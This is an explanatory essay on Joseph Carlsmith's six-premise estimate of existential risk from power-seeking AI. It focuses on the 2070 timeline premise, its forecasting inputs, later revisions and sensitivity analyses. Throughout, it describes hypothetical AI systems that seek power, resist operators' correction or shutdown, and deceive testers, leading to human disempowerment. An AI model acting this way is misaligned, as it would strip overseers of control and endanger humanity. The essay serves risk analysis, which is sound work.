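# The timeline premise in Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI

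## What is the six-premise estimate, and what does its first premise claim?

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* examines whether humans could permanently lose control of their future to AI systems they build. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and made it public in April 2021. He divided the case for concern into six premises, gave each a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a percentage), and multiplied the six together. This gave a probability of about 5% that such a catastrophe happens by 2070, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. The first premise, about timing, is that by 2070 people will be able to build and afford AI systems capable and purposeful enough for the rest of the argument to apply to them. He gave this premise a credence of 65%.

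Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many different agents achieve many different goals, such as money, computing resources, influence over people, and the ability to keep running. An AI system that pursues an objective and understands its own situation has a reason to acquire power almost regardless of what the objective is. If its designers did not intend that objective, a capable system might actively work against the people trying to correct it. This would make it different from an ordinary technological accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the effort. Carlsmith therefore treats power-seeking as the most likely way for unintended AI behaviour to end in existential catastrophe.

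The estimate covers only this route. Carlsmith left out futures in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and those in which misbehaving AI systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He also put less weight than some earlier writers on a very sudden jump in AI capability, or on a single system coming to dominate the world. He said he hoped to lay out the argument so that people could disagree with it productively, and he cared less about defending a particular number.

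### The six premises and how they multiply

The table gives the premises in plain words, with the 2021 credences. "APS systems" are AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, the kind that poses the risk being estimated.

| | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
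| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
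| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence for premises 2 to 6 is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. For example, suppose the chance of rain on Saturday is 30%, and the chance that the organisers cancel an outdoor concert if it rains is 50%. The chance that it rains and they cancel is 30% × 50%, or 15%. The 50% applies only if it rains, and would be much too high as an estimate made without knowing the weather.

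The 40% on premise 5 is also conditional. It assumes a world that can build APS systems, has strong reasons to build them, finds safe ones much harder to make, and has already suffered more than a trillion dollars of damage from systems seeking power that nobody meant them to have. The 40% is the chance that the problem then escalates to total human disempowerment. Carlsmith's implied probability that all five premises come true in the next fifty years is much lower, at 5.4%.

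Written out, the whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He regarded this final figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, while calling the adjustment unprincipled and smaller than the noise in the numbers.

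Carlsmith uses "incentives" in premise 2 in a broad sense. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for making tables, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, there could be incentives to build APS systems just because the most efficient way to make useful AI happens to produce them. The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. An existential catastrophe, in premise 6, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation, a definition he adapted from the philosopher Toby Ord. His 5% doubt about premise 6 allows for the possibility that AI systems that took over would go on to create something good.

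Premise 3, the alignment-difficulty premise, relies on Carlsmith's notion of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than its competence. In a March 2022 lecture, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith compared two employees. One gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence. The other steals the company's money in some very clever way, so that employee is competent but trying to do the wrong thing.

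Much misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system running an electrical grid sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, although its designers wanted it to supply town B too. People in town B might suffer badly, but he thinks the system is much less dangerous because it does not try to hack into extra computers or stop the operators from taking back the grid. He calls a system "fully PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and "practically PS-aligned" if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive.

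Premise 3 uses the weaker, practical standard, which depends on a system's circumstances as well as its objectives. A system that would abuse access to a bank's servers still counts as practically aligned if it never gets that access. Engineers could therefore meet the standard partly by limiting what a system can do and where people use it, without getting its objectives exactly right. This is a large part of why Carlsmith went no higher than 40%. He expected full alignment to be very difficult, but found the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge.

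The premise also makes a comparison with misaligned systems that are at least superficially attractive to deploy. A system that misbehaves so visibly in testing that nobody would release it therefore does not help make the premise true. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to catch many problems in advance, unless the systems were actively and successfully deceiving their testers.

### What counts as an APS system

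Whether the timeline premise is true depends on the definition of APS, and each of the three properties in that definition has a separate purpose. In the lecture, Carlsmith said the first means that the systems are powerful enough to be dangerous if they go wrong. The worry about power-seeking depends on the other two, since a system that does not plan, or does not understand how power would help it, has no evident reason to seek power.

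A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, business, military and political strategy, and social persuasion or manipulation. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should be enough to automate the tasks almost fully, so a program that makes a good chemist somewhat faster would not qualify.

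Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The central example is familiar human planning, as when someone plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. For Carlsmith, a system qualifies if it does something close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour on that assumption, whatever its internal mechanism. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, qualifies because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead towards winning. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. Carlsmith leaves some cases open, including AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft with complex strategies over long stretches of time, but perhaps without representing the long-term consequences of its actions.

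A system can write a plan without engaging in agentic planning. Carlsmith imagines a language model like GPT-3, the text-predicting system that OpenAI released in 2020, continuing a prompt that introduces an excellent business plan. The resulting text might be a very good plan, but unless the system produced it to achieve some objective of its own, it has not engaged in agentic planning and is not an APS system.

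A planner is strategically aware if its models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment, and if it uses those models to make its plans. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests that such a system could answer certain questions about as well as a person could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo plans, and plays Go better than the best humans, but it isn't strategically aware because its models represent only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars aren't either, because they plan routes and predict the movements of other vehicles without a broad model of the world. A language model could contain a great deal of information about power and still not be strategically aware, if it didn't use that information to choose its actions.

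A combination of systems can also have these properties when none of its parts has them all. Carlsmith sketches an automated chief executive built from separate modules. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on the company's long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. No single module runs the company, but the combined system counts for the timeline premise because it plans strategically on the company's behalf.

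### How much the premise demands

To meet the definition, a system has to outperform the best humans, not just typical professionals, but only on some tasks. An AI that was superhuman at hacking and scientific research but bad at plumbing or writing novels could qualify. Many forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "human-level AI" are about a machine that can do more or less everything a person can, so a probability for that event is not a direct check on the 65%. Among the more precise thresholds, Carlsmith preferred a level of automation at which unaided machines perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He chose not to require it because he thought the threat could arise earlier.

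Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for dangerous AI. A threshold can aim to be necessary, so that systems below it pose no threat of this kind, or sufficient, so that any system above it does. Carlsmith wrote that he had yet to hear a good capability threshold that was both, and he leaned towards a necessary one. His definition therefore includes some systems that might not be all that threatening, even in large numbers. This makes the timeline premise easier to satisfy, but anyone who accepts his 65% for it must also consider these weaker systems when judging premises 4 and 5.

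The premise also requires only that building APS systems be feasible, not that anyone build them. Suppose that in 2065 several companies knew how to build an APS system and had the money, but every government had banned it and every company obeyed. The timeline premise would still be true. Premise 2 covers whether people have strong reasons to build such systems, and deployment enters only in premise 4. Carlsmith thought it possible that APS systems would be feasible but never matter much, because collections of specialised tools did all the valuable work. That outcome accounts for most of the 20% probability he gave to premise 2 being false. He gave no dollar figure for "financially feasible", and he conceded that the capability standard was also imprecise, since the tasks that bring power change as society and technology change. As a result, two people could agree on every fact about an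 AI system and still disagree about whether the premise had come true.

### The choice of 2070 and the status of the numbers

Carlsmith chose the year 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims proved right or wrong, not because anything in AI research points to that year. His main arguments do not depend on when the systems arrive, though he noted that timing affects how much can be learned about future risks from today's systems. The 5% estimate excludes any catastrophe after 2070, and he said that a later date would raise the numbers. The 35% he left for the timeline premise being false therefore includes cases where APS systems become feasible after 2070 and cases where they never do.

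Carlsmith asked readers to hold all the numbers "very lightly". He did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for the kind of forecasting that prediction markets require. He gave probabilities mainly because readers learn even less about a writer's beliefs from a phrase like "significant risk". Multiplying his low estimates for the six premises gave about 0.1%, and multiplying his high estimates gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations were on his mind that day. He also had doubts because the whole story seemed to him very specific, and such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. Another reason for doubt was that he had discussed it most with friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about AI.

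Carlsmith also tried the argument with three premises instead of six. He kept the timeline premise at 65% and lowered the alignment-difficulty premise, which no longer assumes strong incentives, to 35%. He then gave 20% to a single final step from deployment to existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%, but he didn't consider the agreement much of a safeguard against bias because he was so used to thinking in six steps.

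Carlsmith argued less for the timeline premise than for any other, except perhaps the last. In his lecture, he called the question really important but then skipped it. In the report, he gave it half a page and based the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He encouraged readers with different expectations to use their own number or choose another milestone.

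## Where did the 65% come from?

Carlsmith did not calculate the 65%. He pointed readers to three reports by his Open Philanthropy colleagues Ajeya Cotra, David Roodman and Tom Davidson, and listed a few figures from Cotra's report, a forecasting website and a survey of AI researchers. He did not say how much weight he put on any of these, and none of them is a forecast of APS systems. The table shows what each one forecasts, with the figures he quoted.

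| Input | Event | Figure quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model (2020) | Transformative AI, with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution | Over 65% by 2070 |
| Roodman's model (2020) | Accelerating growth in world economic output | None |
| Davidson's priors (2021) | AGI, meaning programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human | None |
| Metaculus (April 2021) | Machines reach parity with human intelligence | 54% by 2040 |
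| Metaculus (April 2021) | The first AGI is publicly known | Median date 2038 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2017) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Over 30% or over 50% by 2066, depending on the wording |
| Survey of AI researchers (2017) | Full automation of labour | 3% or 10% by 2066, depending on the wording |

### Cotra's model of training costs

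Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when it would become affordable to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that, with many copies running, would change the course of the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains her method in *Grokking Bioanchors*. One part estimates how much computation training such a model would take with the methods of 2020, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication). The other estimates when a developer could pay for that much computation.

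Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra needed something to compare it with, and she chose the human brain. The approach to which she gave the most weight multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The last term is the number of such horizons the model must train on. It grows with P, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, which she put at around 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α describe how quickly the need for data grows as networks get larger.

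Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback on each guess almost immediately, but a model learning to manage a long research project might work for years before anyone could tell whether a change had helped. She considered values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Her median estimate of the compute needed for training ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the value of H.

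She therefore split this approach into short, medium and long horizons, and added three other ways of reading a training cost off biology. The lifetime anchor counts the computation that a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, on the assumption that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm. The genome anchor gives the model the brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome. Epoch AI lists these medians and weights:

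| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above are far too low | n/a | 10% |

Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and even the lowest anchor is 4,000 times that. Cotra weighted the anchors by her own judgement of which comparisons make sense. She thought the lifetime anchor, for instance, was far too low, partly because it implied a substantial chance that the compute used to train AlphaStar was already enough for transformative AI.

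For the affordability half, Cotra extended three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Combining the two halves gave her about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Carlsmith's "over 65%" by 2070 lies between her figures for 2050 and 2100.

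Cotra's forecast depends heavily on its inputs. Her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but her conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%, according to the critique *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. When she released the work for comment in September 2020, as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the particular estimates as "very much in flux". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky still called hers the forecast he found most informative.

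Cotra's event differs from the timeline premise in ways that could make APS systems feasible either before or after transformative AI. They might come earlier because an AI system could outperform the best human hackers and strategists without causing a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They might come later because Cotra's calculation doesn't account for agency, so a transformative model need not plan or be strategically aware. Carlsmith kept the two ideas separate because "transformative" describes AI's effect on the world, which was part of what he was trying to forecast. The two are more alike on cost, since both concern what people could afford to build, not what they would choose to build.

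### Economic history and reference classes

Roodman's model is about the world economy. He fitted it to estimates of total output going back thousands of years, over which growth itself has tended to speed up. One explanation is that a larger economy supports more people and more research, which produce new ideas and make the economy grow faster still. In its simplest form, output Y grows at a rate

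dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ

If b is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth, with the same percentage increase every year. If b is greater than zero, the percentage increase rises as the economy grows, and output in the equation becomes infinite on a finite date. Real output can't become infinite, so the useful conclusion is only that another large acceleration would fit the long-run record, even though growth has been fairly steady within living memory. AI is one possible cause of such an acceleration.

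Roodman's work helps very little in estimating the probability of APS systems. Carlsmith pointed out that AI could disempower humanity without the economy growing at any particular rate, and growth could also accelerate through automation without a strategically aware planner. The work is mainly useful as a reply to people who consider any radical change this century too strange to take seriously.

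In his 2021 report, Davidson addressed AGI directly but set aside most evidence about how AI was progressing. He asked what someone should expect if they knew only that people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success, and how often comparable research efforts succeed. His method is a variation on Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/m, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(m + n).

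Suppose m is 300. After 65 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1 in 365. That chance falls slightly with each year of failure, and the chance of at least one success by 2070 is about 12%. Davidson also counted attempts in units of research effort and computation instead of years, which gives higher probabilities because both were growing quickly.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports Karnofsky's summary of Davidson's results, which put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. A straight line between the last two gives about 15% by 2070, less than a quarter of Carlsmith's figure. Davidson's AGI must handle almost every cognitive task, while an APS system needs only some powerful ones, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The larger difference is that Cotra's model uses evidence Davidson deliberately left out,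 namely trends in computing and a theory about what training requires. To reach 65%, Carlsmith had to think that this more specific evidence justified a much higher probability than a starting point like Davidson's.

The three reports are not fully independent of one another. Roodman reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, and Cotra took figures for how often synapses fire from Carlsmith's own earlier report on the brain. Shared review may well have improved the work, but agreement among colleagues who read and use one another's research is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

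### Metaculus and the 2017 survey

The other two inputs came from outside Open Philanthropy. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from members of the public. Neither of its figures is for 2070, but a 54% chance of human-level machines by 2040 implies at least that chance by 2070, and presumably a much higher one. Metaculus forecasters therefore seem to have been more confident about human-level machines by 2070 than Carlsmith was about APS systems.

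The comparison is rough because a machine at parity with people may be good at everything without outperforming the best of them at anything, whereas an APS system must outperform the best people at something that brings power. Also, AGI can be "publicly known" only after somebody has built it and announced it. The timeline premise requires neither, which is a reason to expect it to come true sooner.

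Katja Grace and colleagues got different answers in their 2017 survey depending on how they worded the question. They asked some AI researchers how likely an event was by a certain year, and asked others for the year by which it would reach a certain probability. The second wording produced earlier dates. Carlsmith therefore reported the median probability that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 as over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording.

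A second inconsistency was much bigger. The median answer for the full automation of labour by the same year was only 3% or 10%. But if unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so a consistent respondent should give similar answers to both questions. Carlsmith thought the exact numbers deserved little weight. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, called the survey the best existing one of its kind, but saw signs that the researchers "weren't thinking very hard about the questions".

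Even the more optimistic wording is harder to satisfy than the timeline premise, because it covers every task. But a machine could meet the survey's definition without having objectives of its own.

### From the inputs to the number

For around 2070, Davidson's method gives roughly 15%, the survey's question about tasks gives between 30% and somewhat over 50%, Cotra gives over 65%, and Metaculus probably gives more than Cotra. Roodman's model gives no comparable figure. Carlsmith's 65% is within this range and close to Cotra's figure, but he gave no rule for choosing it.

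Carlsmith also had to translate each forecast into one about APS systems. These systems don't need to be as broadly capable and need only be feasible to build, both of which should raise the probability. They must also be capable of planning and strategic awareness, which should lower it. Carlsmith did not quantify these adjustments. His figure is so close to Cotra's that the adjustments may have roughly cancelled out, or he may have considered the event she forecast similar enough to his own, given how uncertain the forecast was.

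Carlsmith defended a lower bound rather than 65% itself. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under about 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident". Someone who says 5% is claiming to be 95% sure that no one will be able to build and afford such systems in almost half a century. He didn't think the difficulty of forecasting justified that much confidence, or acting as though the probability were tiny without saying so. Even Davidson's method, which ignores nearly all the recent evidence, gives a probability above about 10%.

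The floor is much easier to defend than the 65%, but it is no reason to prefer 65% to 40%. Carlsmith also didn't explain why a reader shouldn't choose 85%. Because he didn't derive the 65%, his invitation to substitute another number matters more here.

### What the forecasters said later

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She changed her forecast mainly because she now thought automating most of the work of AI research would probably be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly help build the rest. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

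So part of the ten-year shift came from using a lower threshold rather than from finding that AI was advancing faster. The lower threshold is also closer to the timeline premise, because an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at building AI already has advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, though it would still need the other two properties to be an APS system.

Even 2040 may have been too late a date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traced most of the error in Cotra's original forecast to one input. She had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation (the amount available,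 adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast. Over five years, that is an increase of about 140,000 times instead of about 600.

Cotra based her rate mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined benchmark. She also warned that she had given this part of the model the least thought and that many readers would want to change it. Alexander thinks her estimate missed because the benchmark was old and easy, with few improvements left to find, while frontier AI still had plenty.

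Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had a different objection to the model. He argued that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten credits him with correctly expecting an earlier date, although the new paradigm he had in mind hasn't appeared. Cotra had accepted a version of his point. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model overestimated the probability for the near future, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it for later decades, by which time the field would probably have found other routes. The second correction is more relevant for a deadline as distant as 2070.

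Davidson's later work also pointed to earlier dates. In 2023 he published a new version of Cotra's model that allowed AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth figures into that model and got 2030. These results don't refute Davidson's 2021 priors, which were never meant to include such evidence, but they show that the priors reflected little of his eventual view.

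Cotra's more recent forecasts became outdated within weeks. In January 2026, she predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog, she called her software forecasts much too conservative and raised that figure to over 100 hours.

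All of these revisions favour a timeline credence above 65%, but they change it less than they change the median date. Much of the change moves the expected arrival from one year before 2070 to an earlier one, and the premise is true either way. Faster growth in computation also does not remove the 10% that Cotra set aside for the possibility that all her anchors were far too low.

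## How much does the timeline premise contribute to the 5%?

The timeline premise accounts for a fairly small part of the reduction from 100% to 5%. If Carlsmith had been certain in 2021 that people would be able to build and afford APS systems by 2070, and had kept his other five credences, his estimate would have risen from 5.1% to 7.9%. Certainty about the alignment-difficulty premise would have raised it to 12.8%. The timeline premise can lower the estimate much more than it can raise it, because a reader who thinks APS systems are very unlikely by 2070 can bring it close to zero while accepting the rest of the argument.

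### The risk if the timeline premise is true

The 7.9% is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that the timeline premise is true. Each of Carlsmith's later credences already assumes that the earlier premises hold, so the calculation just leaves out the first number:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

Carlsmith noted that his numbers would go up on the assumption that somebody develops sufficiently advanced systems. In 2021 he gave a 65% probability that such systems would be feasible. Assuming only that they are feasible multiplies the final figure by 1/0.65, or 1.54, which raises it from 5.1% to about 8%.

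The probability of catastrophe is 7.9% if the timeline premise is true, and 9.9% if people also have strong incentives to build APS systems. It rises to 24.7% if safe systems also turn out to be much harder to make, to 38% if misaligned systems then do a trillion dollars of damage, and to 95% if they permanently disempower humanity. Learning that the timeline premise is true would therefore leave most of the original doubt in place.

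The conditional risk still covers only catastrophes by 2070. It averages over worlds where APS systems become feasible early and worlds where this happens in 2069, which leaves almost no time for the events in the remaining premises to occur.

Comparing one forecaster's conditional risk with another's final figure can exaggerate how much they disagree. In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates reports that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the probability of catastrophe given the invention of AI at 15%. That is about three times Carlsmith's 5%, but the 5% allows for the possibility that the systems do not become feasible in time. The Future Fund's figure is only about 1.9 times Carlsmith's conditional estimate of 7.9%. Part of the remaining gap may come from Carlsmith's deadline, because the Future Fund, as Bates notes, counted catastrophes at any time after the invention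 of AI.

### Why the alignment-difficulty premise could raise the figure further

The final estimate is the product of the credences in the premises, so halving the credence in the timeline premise halves the estimate, to 2.6%, and so does halving any other credence. Since no probability can exceed 100%, raising the timeline premise's 65% can multiply the estimate by at most 1.54, while raising a credence of 40% can multiply it by up to 2.5.

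The table shows how the final figure changes when one credence is raised to 100% and the other five stay the same. All the results are calculated from the 2021 numbers, and the last column uses logarithms, as explained below.

| Premise | 2021 credence | Final figure at 100% | Increase | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | 1.54 times | 14.5% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 1.25 times | 7.5% |
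| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 2.5 times | 30.9% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | 1.54 times | 14.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 2.5 times | 30.9% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 1.05 times | 1.7% |

Carlsmith assigns 65% to both the timeline premise and the high-impact failures premise, so each lowers the final estimate by the same proportion. The timeline premise doesn't count for more because it comes first, since the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

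Raising the timeline credence from 65% to 75% adds about 0.8 percentage points to the final figure, while raising the alignment-difficulty credence from 40% to 50% adds about 1.3. The same ten-point increase has a larger effect on the lower credence because ten points is a larger fraction of 40% than of 65%.

The 12.8% for alignment difficulty applies to someone who is sure that safe APS systems would be much harder to build if APS systems became feasible and people had strong incentives to build them. It still assumes a 35% chance that APS systems will not become feasible by 2070. For someone who is sure that all of the first three premises are true, the figure is the 24.7% given earlier.

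### Dividing the reduction among the premises

Multiplying the six credences reduces 100% to 5.1%, a loss of 94.9 percentage points. Subtraction doesn't give a stable measure of how much each premise contributes to this loss, because the result depends on the order of multiplication. If the timeline premise comes first, it lowers the running product from 100% to 65%, a drop of 35 points, or 37% of the total loss. If it comes last, it lowers the product from 7.9% to 5.1%, which is only 3% of the total loss.

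Logarithms solve this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, whatever their order. One way to use them is to count halvings. A credence of 50% halves the running product once, a credence of 25% halves it twice, and in general a credence p contributes

log₂(1/p) halvings.

Getting from 100% to 5.1% takes 4.28 halvings. The timeline premise contributes 0.62 of them, or about 15%, and the five later premises contribute the rest. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each contribute 1.32, or about 31%.

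These shares measure how much doubt Carlsmith expressed about each premise, on a scale where the doubts add up. They don't divide up the risk itself, because every route to catastrophe in his argument needs all six premises. It would therefore make no sense to say that timelines cause 15% of the danger. A premise can also have a small share and still be important. If Carlsmith had been certain of the timeline premise, its share would have been zero, but his argument would still have depended on it.

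The shares also don't measure how confident Carlsmith was in each number. Someone might be confident that 40% is about right for alignment difficulty but unsure whether the probability for timelines is closer to 20% or 95%. Timelines would then cause more of the uncertainty in their final figure than alignment difficulty, even though they account for less of the reduction.

Another limitation is that the shares depend on how the argument is divided into steps. In Carlsmith's three-premise version, the timeline premise's share is 14%, almost the same as before, and the conditional risk is 7.0%. But the last step, which has a probability of 20%, accounts for 52% of the reduction because it combines doubts that the longer version spreads over three premises. The result for timelines therefore depends less on how the steps are grouped than any ranking of the later premises does.

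### What other timeline credences would give

The next table replaces the 65% timeline credence with several other values and again leaves Carlsmith's other 2021 credences unchanged. For comparison, the last column applies the same values to the alignment-difficulty premise and keeps the timeline premise at 65%.

| Credence | Final figure if used for timelines | Final figure if used for alignment difficulty |
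|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 40% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 65% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 7.9% | 12.8% |

Raising the probability of the timeline premise from 65% to 90% cuts the chance that APS systems remain out of reach in 2070 from about one in three to one in ten, but it adds only two percentage points to the final 5% estimate. Lowering the probability to 30% cuts that estimate by more than half.

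Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's floor of about 10% for timelines, along with his later premises, must arrive at a final estimate between 0.8% and 7.9%. The roughly 15% from Davidson's method would give about 1.2%. The choice of timeline forecast can therefore change the final estimate severalfold, mostly by lowering it.

The table leaves out the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would have added for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and this omission matters most at the low end. At a timeline credence of 10%, the addition could be larger than the 0.8% from the main argument, although part of it would shrink too, since it includes cases in which people build APS systems without strong incentives to do so. The table also keeps the later credences fixed, but a different arrival date might change them.

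### Carlsmith's sensitivity tests

The timeline premise can explain little of the rise from about 5% to about 40% when Carlsmith used high-end values for all six premises. Even with that premise at 100%, the other five would have to multiply to 40%, about five times their product in his central estimate. Credences of about 83% on each of the five would produce that figure.

Using all the high values at once is an extreme test because it assumes Carlsmith was too low on every premise. He also tried a rough model that sampled a credence for each premise from a range, so a high value for one could occur with a low value for another. This narrowed the spread of results a little, but he warned that it missed certain correlations. For instance, someone who underestimates the difficulty of alignment may also be too optimistic about containing the systems that go wrong.

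Carlsmith's central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%. To reach 1% by changing only the timeline premise, he would have had to lower his credence in it from 65% to about 13%, so his views on the later premises were probably changing too. He added that readers might find the variation towards higher risk especially worrying.

### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Bates, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, focused mainly on the spread of possible credences. He argued that people who multiply single best guesses overlook how easily one low number can pull down the whole product. High values don't offset low ones in a product the way they do in a sum. If the first four steps of an argument each have a probability of 60% and the fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% can't raise it.

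Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that somebody had invented AGI, so his model has no timeline premise and its results should be compared with the 7.9%, not the 5.1%. He also set no deadline for the catastrophe. The respondents don't seem to have shared a definition of AGI, since one of them seriously gave a past date for its invention.

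His steps resemble Carlsmith's later premises, with an extra one to exclude cases where people deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task. The average answers were:

| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems initially much harder to build | 72.8% |
| No deliberate catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| Exposure to inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
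| Permanent disempowerment of roughly all humanity | 57.0% |
| Existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These multiply to 18.7%. Asked directly for the overall probability, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the world is more likely than not a low-risk one, and gave 1.6% as his best single estimate. Open Philanthropy later awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest, noting that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

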